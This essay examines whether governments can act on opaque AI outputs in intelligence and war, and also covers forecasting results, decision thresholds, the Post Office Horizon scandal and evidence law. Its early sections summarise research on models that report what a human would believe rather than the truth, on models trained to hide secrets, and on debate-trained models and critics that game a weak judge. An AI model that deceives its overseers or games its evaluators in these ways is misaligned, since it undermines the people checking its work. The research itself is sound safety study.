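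The AI's predictor uses the camera's recent pictures and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show afterwards. People judge whether the predicted pictures look good, and the system uses their judgments to choose actions. Some actions are too complicated for people to follow. One series might let a thief take the diamond and put a false picture in front of the camera, so the predicted video would show the diamond safe.

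To predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent that someone will tamper with the camera. Christiano and colleagues want to train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's internal information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The obvious method is to train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in complicated ones.

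Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The first, called the direct translator, converts what the predictor represents about the vault into an answer. The second, called the human simulator, answers with what a person watching the video would believe. They agree on every simple case, because people get those right. If someone steals the diamond and tampers with the camera to hide the theft, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the people providing the training answers make mistakes, the training will favour the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

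A network that predicts satellite images of a missile base could have a similar problem. It might learn that certain launchers are inflatable from movements in the wind that no analyst has noticed. If it learned to answer questions by copying analysts who believed those launchers were real, it could call them real too, even though its image predictions depended on their being decoys.

More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues support having many independent sensors. But they worry that a sufficiently capable system could deceive all of them, and they consider it dangerous to depend on adding sensors faster than a system can defeat them. They are concerned with the worst case, so they count a method as a failure if they can describe any plausible situation in which it would go wrong. A method that fails this test might still work well on the systems that agencies use today.

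#### Why good feedback is not enough

Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proved that one broad family of solutions cannot come with a guarantee. The paper defines a truthful answer as one that is correct, and an honest answer as one that reports what the system itself treats as most probable. It considers any training method that gives feedback on a system's behaviour and does not distinguish between systems that perform equally well.

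Suppose an engineer trains a model to say whether computer code is correct, and labels every training example accurately. The model could get perfect marks by learning to report either whether the code is correct or whether the engineer would call it correct. These answers differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice, which the training cannot include. Friedl and colleagues prove that this training may produce the second kind of model even if all the feedback was right. They also prove that if the engineer's mistakes follow a learnable pattern, every model that performs perfectly by their definition will report the engineer's judgment.

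The first result shows only that honesty is not certain, not that it is unlikely. The proof also concerns idealised systems that respond optimally to any change in their environment, which no real system does. It leaves open methods that examine a model's internal activity as well as its answers. But it does rule out a supplier's possible argument that a model must be honest about things nobody can check because it was always right about things people could check.

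#### Testing for knowledge that a model withholds

Researchers who want to test a method for extracting hidden information need to know what the model is hiding. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models to keep secrets that the researchers had chosen. They trained one model, for example, to write replies that fitted a female user while denying that it knew the user's sex. They then tested which techniques helped a second AI, acting as an auditor, guess the secret.

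Many of the techniques did better than simple questioning. The best ones did not need access to the model's internal activity. The auditor wrote the beginning of a reply, and the model revealed the secret as it continued the text. This is encouraging, but a secret that researchers added through brief extra training may be easier to extract than one a model acquired in ordinary training.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) addresses this concern by using models that already give false or incomplete answers on censored subjects. Asking the same model whether its answer was truthful worked well for detecting lies. But the researchers excluded ambiguous answers, so the method might do worse on the half-truths that an analyst would find hardest to judge. They could also look up the censored facts, which an agency cannot do for an adversary's secret plans.

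*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes that developers train a model on feedback from evaluators of varying quality and tell it how good each evaluator was. Users would then ask the model to answer as if an ideal evaluator were going to check its work. But no ideal evaluator exists to provide training examples, so the model has to extrapolate from weaker ones, and users cannot check whether it has done so correctly.

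### Debate between models

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two equally capable AI systems should argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge, who could be a person. They hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than exposing one. If so, an analyst who could not find a flaw in a claim might still recognise it when the opposing system pointed it out. The method could also improve training, because the people giving feedback would make fewer mistakes for the model to imitate.

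In early experiments, debate helped judges when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge, but it did not consistently help when everyone had the same information. A decision-maker who has not seen the intelligence is closer to the first situation, though in those experiments there was always a text with the right answer.

Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate unfamiliar scientific subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They chose subjects and participants so that about half of the human judges would start with a false belief. The share of judges who chose the correct one of two statements rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent afterwards. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer, which might be wrong. The gain from debate is encouraging, but random guessing would be right half the time. A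 group vote that gave more weight to confident judges reached 65.3 per cent.

The effect of debate on AI judges varied by model. When the judges had no instructions about what to believe, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. An agency therefore cannot assume that a cheap model will judge a better one well.

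Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such differences. They had one model solve programming and logic problems, a second criticise the solution, and a weaker third judge it. Criticism helped in three of the five combinations they tested, mostly by making the judge less likely to accept wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Where criticism did not help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking after reading the criticism. Five combinations are too few to establish a general rule. Further rounds of argument gave no measurable benefit, so an agency might get most of the benefit from a single independent critique.

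Debate can also be part of a model's training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model at Google DeepMind to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to persuade it of wrong answers, so the model's rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic also argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the critic and 72.6 per cent without it, compared with 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded the model for actually correct answers.

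The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, even against correct solutions. Limits of up to 150 words solved this but could prevent a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead models to manipulate the judge unless developers add such restrictions.

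They could see when the judge was being fooled because mathematics problems have known answers, and the tasks Elasky and colleagues used were also easy to verify. In the imaginary vault, a critic might point out that a shadow in the video falls in the wrong direction, and a person could then check it. If the false picture were perfect, the judge would hear one model claim that the diamond was gone and another that it was safe, and nothing in the video would show which was right.

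## Is it ever reasonable to act on information that no person can check?

Sometimes no available check confirms a claim, and the decision-maker still has to choose, because ignoring a warning is also a choice. The decision may concern one ship or a whole war. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces a collection of articles on AI and governments' decisions to go to war.

### Whether proven reliability is enough

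People often rely on things that work for reasons nobody knows. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and they are still uncertain why lithium steadies moods. The philosopher Alex John London used these examples in 2019 to argue that doctors may also rely on an opaque diagnostic program if careful trials show that it is accurate. He pointed out that plausible explanations have a poor record in medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because their theory of breast cancer implied that removing more tissue would prevent recurrence, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

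Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, make a similar argument for computer simulations, which have too many steps for anyone to follow. Their main premise comes from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it results from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. They add that people can establish that a process is reliable without following its steps. If both premises are true, opacity alone does not make it unreasonable to believe a result.

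Durán and Formanek ask for more than standard reliabilism does, because they want researchers to have reasons for trusting the methods they use to show reliability. They list four sources of such reasons, most of which would be hard to draw on for a war-warning system.

Engineers can verify that a program does its calculations correctly and validate its results against measurements. The KGB could have verified VRYAN's arithmetic, but it had no measurements of American intentions. Researchers can also test whether models built in different ways agree, as one team did with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. Ten versions of VRYAN might also have agreed if they all assumed that a superior power would attack. The third source is a history of success and failure, and the fourth is expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own.

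A machine's track record is the hardest evidence to obtain. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that war is rare and unpredictable, so AI's success in commerce is a poor guide to how it will perform in war. Secrecy adds to the problem. An adversary who planned an attack and then abandoned it will seldom admit it, so nobody can tell whether the warning was right.

Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. London discusses a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Its predictions were accurate because hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care. A hospital that responded by giving them less care could have killed some of them. Similarly, a border post that nobody attacks because it has a large garrison would get a low risk score, but moving the garrison in response might lead to an attack.

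A forecast of war can also help bring one about. *GenAI and synthetic foresight at the brink* (2026) warns of self-fulfilling prophecies in nuclear crises, in which simulated futures shape the behaviour they were meant to predict. If a country mobilises because its software predicts an attack, and the mobilisation frightens its rival into attacking first, the prediction will count as correct in the software's track record. The argument is theoretical, but it identifies an error that scoring predictions against outcomes would not reveal.

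London himself would restrict each system to the tasks on which people have tested it. With that restriction, the argument from reliability supports using an opaque network to translate intercepts or count vehicles, because agencies can collect thousands of cases with known answers. The argument gives little support to acting on a machine's estimate that a particular government is about to attack.

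### Whether people who use force owe reasons

In 1979 the American law professor Charles Nesson imagined a yard with 25 prisoners, 24 of whom kill a guard while the other hides. A witness sees this from too far away to recognise anyone. Each prisoner is 96 per cent likely to be guilty, which may be more reliable than many eyewitness identifications, yet most people think it would be wrong to convict any of them on that figure. The figure is the same for the innocent man as for the others, and it is not based on anything he did.

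This intuition supports an argument against relying on accuracy alone. The first premise is that anyone who uses force or coercion owes reasons that other people, such as the target, a court or another government, can examine. The second is that an accuracy rate describes how often a system is right in general and gives no evidence about the case at hand, so it is not such a reason. The conclusion is that even a very accurate score cannot justify detaining someone or boarding a ship.

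Reasons also help people correct mistakes. If officials tell a journalist that they suspect him because he travels to Peshawar and telephones militants, he can show them his articles. If they have just a score, he can only deny that it is right.

The prison example is about punishment, but much military action is meant to prevent harm. A crew that shoots down an incoming missile blames nobody, and it would be strange to require the crew to give an explanation that the missile's owner could contest. The duty to give reasons is strongest when a government detains, sanctions or kills a particular person because of what it thinks he has done.

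A common reply is that people's judgments can't always be checked either. Experienced officers act on hunches, and their explanations afterwards may be rationalisations. Governments also act on secret sources whom they can't question. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States told the UN that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The main source was an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence did not let the CIA question. He later admitted that he had invented the story.

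The reply shows that governments have often used force without adequate reasons, but that is a poor reason to do so more often. It also leaves out the difference between secrecy and opacity. Someone with the right access could have questioned Curveball and compared his story with records in Iraq. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that the government could not keep a terrorism suspect under a control order, which restricted his movements, without telling him enough about the case to answer it. Lawyers with security clearance could examine the secret evidence on his behalf, but clearance would not help a lawyer interpret a neural network's weights.

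But the reply shows that the duty cannot require a full account of how an idea arose, because people can't give one either. It is more reasonable to demand evidence that supports the claim, regardless of who or what first suggested it. If a program flags a ship and an officer then finds centrifuge parts on its manifest, the manifest is evidence that a court can examine. Under this version of the duty, agencies may use opaque systems but must find evidence that people can read before they use force.

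### Whether machines can predict an adversary's choices

Intelligence work often involves predicting what an adversary will choose to do. In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Brenner (2026), former head of American counterintelligence policy, argues that AI is poorly suited to such predictions. It often lacks data on closed states such as North Korea, and some of the data it has will be false. It learns from the past, so it tends to miss what has never happened before. Governments also react to one another, so acting on a prediction can change what the adversary does. Brenner concludes that AI cannot replace human judgement in strategic decisions or end surprise attacks.

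Brenner's best example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. By his account, a disagreement over the risks kept American U-2 spy planes from flying over Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that there were no Soviet offensive missiles there, because the Soviet Union had never done anything like that before. A system trained only on history would tend to make the same mistake. John McCone, then the CIA's director, did suspect missiles, because he thought the island's new Soviet air defences must be protecting something valuable.

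So one person saw past the precedent when the professional analysts did not. Brenner's other cases are also human failures. In 1973 the head of Israeli military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not risk crossing the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it was about to. He had correctly dismissed a similar warning that spring, so his track record looked good. These cases show that surprise is hard to prevent, but not that machines would be worse than people at preventing it.

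Any forecaster also faces a limit. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* points out that even a perfect intelligence can lose, because adversaries learn to avoid being predictable. Unpredictability makes a choice harder to forecast, but it does less to hide the preparations that follow. If a commander tosses a coin to choose between two roads, nobody can predict his choice more than half the time, but a satellite may still see his lorries once they are on the road.

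#### What AI forecasters achieved in 2026

The forecasting platform Metaculus has compared teams of AI systems with teams of professional forecasters on questions whose answers nobody yet knew. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
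|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The difference in the latest season could easily be due to chance, though this does not prove that the teams are equally good. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's results up to May, treated most earlier claims that AI had caught up as unreliable, because researchers had tested models on past events whose outcomes might have been available to the models. That objection does not apply to live questions like these.

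In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup forecasting tournament for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions covered only four months. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate how they would do now.

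Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to this comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024, although teams do better. The company also suspects that some AI systems mostly copy prediction markets, since GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, and the Metaculus results for 2026 weaken its case because they use recent human forecasts. But copying is a serious concern for intelligence agencies, because no market sets a price on questions such as whether a hidden missile brigade will move on Thursday.

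Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, suggests that machines have caught up because they can do proper analysis where people, short of time, often use judgement. An AI can do in half an hour research that would take the forecaster a week. This advantage should be greatest where there is plenty to read, and smallest against an adversary who publishes little and lies about what it withholds.

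Decision-makers also need answers to conditional questions, such as how China would respond if the United States boarded one of its ships. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there think that the systems have improved but remain worse than top superforecasters. The institute is now studying the problem with a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which nobody can do with a real crisis.

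The results show that machines can sometimes forecast political events as well as people. Brenner does not claim otherwise, and the summary of his longer article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026), accepts that AI will improve short-term political forecasting. His narrower claim, that AI cannot be relied on to foresee an unprecedented move by a secretive government, remains untested. Governments are buying AI forecasts anyway, and Mantic, an AI forecasting company, has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

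### What refusing a better source costs

London called a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models in medicine "a lethal prejudice". Patients die when doctors miss a disease that an opaque program would have found. The equivalent argument in intelligence is that if an opaque system is more accurate than the alternatives, and people die when a government fails to act on a true warning, then a government that refuses to use the system is accepting avoidable deaths.

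Suppose analysts using readable evidence would warn of 60 attacks in 100, while an opaque system would warn of 80 with no more false alarms. Refusing to use the system would leave 20 more attacks without a warning. It would be hard to tell the victims' families that the government had ignored the better source because nobody could explain how it worked.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the system raises no more false alarms. If it finds the extra 20 attacks by raising hundreds of additional alarms, using it could cause more deaths than it prevents. The people harmed may also not be the people who benefit. A patient accepts the risk of a wrong diagnosis for the sake of her own health, but the crew of a wrongly boarded ship gain nothing from the boarding.

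Even when both premises hold, they show only that the agency should use the system. Analysts who combine its warnings with their own evidence might warn of 85 attacks. Refusing to use a system is hardest to defend when the alternative is no forecast. A forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, whereas one from FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars.

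### How probable a warning must be

A decision-maker can use a simple rule to decide whether to act on a warning. Let B be the gain from acting on a true warning and C the loss from acting on a false one, both compared with doing nothing. If the warning is true with probability p, acting has an average value of pB − (1 − p)C, which is above zero only when p is greater than C/(B + C). If C is nine times B, the decision-maker should act only if the warning is more than 90 per cent likely to be true.

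The threshold depends on both the warning and the action. This table uses invented values for a warning that a ship is carrying parts for a nuclear weapon.

| Action | B | C | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph the ship from a satellite | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Ask the next port to inspect it | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Board it by force | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| Sink it | 10 | 990 | 99% |

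A warning that is 70 per cent likely to be correct would justify the photograph and the inspection but not the boarding. Precautions that take very little money or effort can be worthwhile even when a warning is only a few per cent likely to be correct. The American analysts who dismissed Soviet fears in 1984 failed to consider this.

Under the rule, a large enough benefit can outweigh harm to innocent people. Someone who believes governments owe reasons for using force would reject this and treat the threshold as a minimum that a warning must meet before anyone considers the reasons.

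#### When nobody knows how good the probability is

The p in the rule is the chance that the warning is true, which may differ from the probability the system reports. Suppose a system gives the ship warning a probability of 95 per cent. The decision-maker thinks there is an even chance that the system is well calibrated, and otherwise that only 60 per cent of such claims prove true. Her p is the average of 95 and 60, or 77.5 per cent, so she should not board. She would have to be about 86 per cent sure that the system was well calibrated for her p to reach 90 per cent.

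An agency that uses a system repeatedly has a further reason for caution, because poor calibration would affect every decision. In this example, 100 boardings would lead to about five mistakes if the system was well calibrated and 40 if it was not. The agency might therefore require evidence that at least 90 per cent of such claims are true. Establishing this with 95 per cent confidence would take 29 claims in a row that proved true, and few agencies will ever have that many comparable cases.

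With enough past results, engineers can correct a system's probabilities without understanding how it works. Metaculus did this with a formula fitted to earlier forecasts, and *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the formula improved the systems' average Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Some successful developers also cap their systems' probabilities, because one very confident mistake can cancel a season's gains. If an agency capped its system at 95 per cent, no output could by itself meet the 99 per cent threshold for sinking the ship.

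Without any track record, the decision-maker has to start from what she knew before the warning. If one ship in 20 on this route carries weapons parts, the odds that a given ship carries them are 1 to 19. A 90 per cent probability means odds of 9 to 1, and to justify that increase, the system would have to be 171 times as likely to flag a ship with the parts as one without them. If the supplier cannot show anything close to that ratio, the system's stated probability does not give her grounds for boarding.

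#### When to wait for a check

Checking the warning first is a third choice. Suppose that boarding has a B of 10 and a C of 90, and that a perfectly reliable check would reduce the value of the outcome by K, including any harm from the delay. If she waits for the check, she boards only when the warning is true, so the average value is pB − K. Waiting is better than doing nothing if K is less than pB, and better than boarding at once if K is less than (1 − p)C, so the check is worthwhile only if K is below both.

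| Probability that the warning is true | Most that a perfect check is worth |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 80% | 8 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 4.5 |
| 99% | 0.9 |

A check is most useful at the threshold for acting, where the decision-maker is least sure whether to act. If the check takes little effort, she should nearly always wait for the result. A ship may take days to reach port, and in the 2026 case officials could check the original data in the meantime. An agency with an untested system gains even more from checking, because each check adds a case to the system's track record.

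If waiting could do harm, the right choice depends on the probability. Suppose the ship may reach a hostile port tomorrow, so that K is 6. At 80 per cent she should still wait, because waiting has an average value of 2 and boarding at once has an average value of −10. At 95 per cent she should board now, because the average value of boarding is 5 and that of waiting is 3.5. But if the 95 per cent figure comes from a system of unknown calibration, she should use her own lower estimate, which will often favour waiting.

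Sometimes no check is possible, as when a missile warning leaves only minutes to respond. The decision-maker then has to judge whether the information is likely enough to be correct to justify acting on it, but she may have a less drastic option that requires less certainty. A commander can order bombers to take off and recall them later, though the adversary might see this as preparation for an attack. A nuclear launch on a false warning would be so terrible that the commander would need to be extremely close to 100 per cent certain before launching, and no test could show that a system's warnings were that reliable.

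### Leads and grounds for action

Much of the disagreement disappears when an agency uses an opaque output only as a lead, to decide where to look next. Suppose a program flags a ship, a satellite photographs it as a result, and the photograph shows missile containers on deck. The photograph is then the reason for boarding. Nobody needs to verify the lead first, because the purpose of following it is to find evidence that people can examine.

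| Position | Use as a lead | Use as the sole ground for an irreversible act |
|---|---|---|
| Proven reliability is enough | Accepts | Accepts if tests cover this kind of case |
| People who use force owe reasons | Accepts, with limits on intrusive searches | Rejects, with a possible exception for defence against an immediate attack |
| Machines are poorly suited to predicting adversaries | Accepts | Rejects for forecasts of an adversary's choices |
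| Refusing a better source costs lives | Accepts, and may require it | Accepts if the source is more accurate and waiting would cost more |

The British officials in the Turing Institute's exercise made much the same distinction. They were willing to start an investigation based on an AI output, but not to take high-stakes action on it alone. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the debate in medicine and similarly finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

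Following a lead can still do harm. Reading someone's messages because a program flagged them is itself coercive, so it needs a higher threshold than photographing a ship at sea. Investigators who follow enough leads may also find something suspicious by chance, just as the KGB's long list of indicators was bound to produce alarms in peacetime. They should compare what they find on flagged ships with what they find on ships chosen at random.

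A lead can also become a ground for action without anyone deciding that it should. An analyst puts a flagged name on a watch list, another agency copies the list, and a third cites the entry as evidence. To prevent this, the analyst has to note in the record that the name came from a program and that nobody has confirmed it, and anyone who copies the record has to keep that note.

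## Who answers for a decision that rests on an opaque output?

The British Post Office is a well-documented case of an institution trusting its computer over people. In 1999 it began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed contractors called subpostmasters ran most branches and entered each transaction into Horizon, which calculated how much cash the branch should hold. When a branch held less, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted her for theft, fraud or false accounting. It usually brought these prosecutions itself, without the police.

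Faults in Horizon had created many of these shortfalls. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. The yearly rate had risen more than sixfold. The rise could have meant that Horizon was detecting thefts that would previously have been missed, or that it was reporting losses that had never happened, but each court saw only the defendant in front of it.

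### The presumption that a computer was working

Until 2000, English law put the burden of proof on whoever relied on a computer's output. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) quotes the test in section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. The prosecution had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to believe the statement was inaccurate because of improper use of the computer, and that the computer was working properly or any fault had not affected the document.

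In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended repealing section 69 without a replacement. It reasoned that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by data-entry mistakes. Parliament repealed the section, and since 2000 the courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was working.

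For subpostmasters, this first step was usually impossible. The evidence of faults was in Fujitsu's error logs, and the Post Office controlled what defendants learned about them. In 2010 Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, stood trial for stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers asked for records of Horizon's faults and argued that she could not have a fair trial without them. The judge let the trial go ahead, the jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

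The presumption also has the same base-rate problem as SKYNET. Suppose Horizon produced 100,000 branch accounts a year and got 99.9 per cent of them right. It would still get 100 wrong. If all 100 showed false shortfalls, and dishonest subpostmasters caused another 100 real ones, half of the shortfalls that reached an investigator would be false. A court would be right to find that the system usually worked, but it needed to know how often a disputed shortfall was real.

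Horizon was less opaque than a neural network. Fujitsu's engineers could trace many of its faults, and had recorded some of them. The subpostmasters' problem was mainly secrecy, and disclosure would have solved much of it. If the Post Office had used a neural network to identify thieves, it could have given the defence every weight without explaining why the network had picked out Mrs Misra.

### Who has answered for Horizon

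In 2019 the High Court ruled that the first version of Horizon was not remotely robust, in a case brought by 555 claimants, most of them subpostmasters. According to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, the Post Office spent more than £100 million trying to stop subpostmasters proving that the system was to blame. In May 2024 Parliament quashed around 900 convictions with a single Act.

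A public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. The volume concentrated on the harm to subpostmasters and their families, and found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result. Williams also concluded that some senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the first version of Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office still maintained that Horizon's data were always accurate. He left the detailed question of who was to blame to a later volume.

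So far the public has paid more than the people who made the decisions. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that more than 14,000 claimants had received about £1.73 billion by the end of September 2026. In June, the police were still investigating, and Computer Weekly reported that the solicitors' regulator had referred a former head of the Post Office's legal department to a disciplinary tribunal for failing to give oral evidence to the inquiry. The regulator noted that the referral concerned conduct after the main events.

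The Post Office is also still defending convictions that rest on older software. Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals* reports that the Post Office decided to contest three appeals, two involving a system called Capture, although its chairman had told Parliament that legislation should overturn such convictions together. He said that the Post Office, as the original prosecutor, had to follow the rules of the courts. In October 2026 the government announced an independent investigation into the software that came before Horizon.

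### The stalled reform of the presumption

In January 2025 the government asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption that computers work correctly. In its announcement, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the Ministry of Justice attributed the wrongful convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and warned that no change to the presumption could stop a party from misleading a court. That is true, since even under section 69 someone could have certified that Horizon was working and been believed. But if the Post Office had been required to prove that Horizon worked, it would at least have had to ask the system's engineers about faults, and someone would have had to sign a statement that could later be shown to be false.

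The ministry would limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud detector. It would exclude evidence that it considers merely recorded by a device, such as breathalyser readings, reports of data extracted from phones, photographs and text messages. This distinction is hard to defend, because a breathalyser calculates its reading from a sensor and an extraction program has to interpret the data it finds. The practical reason for it is that courts deal with large numbers of driving offences, and prosecutors would struggle to prove the device's reliability in every case.

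The consultation closed in April 2025. The ministry promised to publish a summary of the responses "in due course" but does not appear to have done so, and the presumption remains in place.

### The American proposal for evidence from AI

American federal courts already test experts for reliability. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling an expert must show that her testimony will help the court and rests on enough facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. If she relied on an AI tool, the reliability requirement covers the tool too. But an ordinary witness may also report what a machine concluded. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin says no rule squarely prevents a police officer, for example, from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (quoted in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*).

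The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The first draft applied Rule 702's tests to any "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The committee voted 8–1 to publish the draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Some commenters said there was no problem to solve yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said parties were already offering such evidence, especially in criminal cases.

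In May 2026 the committee produced a narrower draft that covers only AI. A party offering an AI output would ordinarily have to notify the other side and bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. Under the draft's explanatory note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a court should usually find that the party has not shown it to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert explain how developers trained the system and by producing validation studies that show a low error rate.

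| Rule | What someone has to prove |
|---|---|
| Section 69 (England, until 2000) | The prosecution proves that the computer was working properly |
| Presumption (England, since 2000) | The defendant produces evidence of a fault, then the prosecution proves that the computer was working |
| Redrafted Rule 707 (United States, not in force) | Whoever offers the output proves that the system is reliable for this kind of case |

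Under both English rules, the test is whether the computer was working. This is a poor test for a neural network, which can run exactly as its engineers intended and still label an inflatable decoy as a missile launcher. The American draft has a better test, and under the note judges should consider whether developers tested the system in circumstances similar to the case. But the redrafted rule defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it would probably not have covered Horizon, which added up transactions, though the first draft might have.

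The committee set the draft aside for further study. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that expert panellists at the committee's October 2026 meeting in Boston struggled to distinguish AI-generated evidence from ordinary uses of software. By November, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026), officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. Even if the committee revives Rule 707, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that it could not take effect for more than three years.

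Bellin's own answer, "the hearsay solution", starts from the rule that generally excludes statements made outside court. The committee thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply, because its remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. One could as easily conclude that a statement whose source nobody can cross-examine should face a stricter test.

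### The double black box

Mrs Misra at least had a trial, at which her lawyers could ask for the records. A person whom an intelligence agency watches, or a crew whose ship a navy boards, will seldom get one. National security agencies work in secret, so outsiders struggle to learn what they did. If an agency also relies on opaque systems, even its own officials may not know why it acted. The American law professor Ashley Deeks calls this a "double black box". In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she argues that it will make the usual overseers' work harder, and that no single remedy will be enough.

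#### Congress

The congressional intelligence committees have a legal right to know about significant intelligence activities. They can hold closed hearings, demand documents and withhold money. But they have few staff who understand the technology, and they depend on agencies to tell them what happened. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book, summarises Deeks's concern that legislators may not know whether officials used AI to produce an important intelligence report, and so may not know which failures to investigate. The senators who demanded inquiries into the false report on the Chinese ship cited only public reports, which fits this concern. If an agency also used a chatbot to write its reports to Congress, the committees would themselves be relying on opaque output.

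#### Government lawyers

Lawyers inside the agencies are among the few overseers who see operations before they happen. *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from Deeks's book published by the Miller Center, describes the difficulties they would face with an AI tool. They may not be able to trace the data behind it, particularly if a contractor trained it, and so cannot tell whether the government collected some of that data unlawfully. They can ask a human policymaker which factors she weighed, but they cannot ask an algorithm. Some laws also assume that a person will make a particular judgement, and a lawyer has to decide whether a program may make it instead.

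Deeks expects power to shift from lawyers and policymakers to engineers, who decide which outcomes a system should prioritise. An engineer who sets a threshold for flagging suspects is deciding how many innocent people an agency will investigate, perhaps without anyone noticing that this is a legal question.

#### Inspectors general and whistleblowers

Inspectors general can read classified files, interview staff and check whether an agency followed its own rules. For an opaque system, they could ask for test results and count how often analysts overruled it. But they can only examine records that somebody kept, and the heads of the defence and intelligence agencies can block some investigations on national security grounds. The president can also dismiss them, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17, including the one at the Pentagon.

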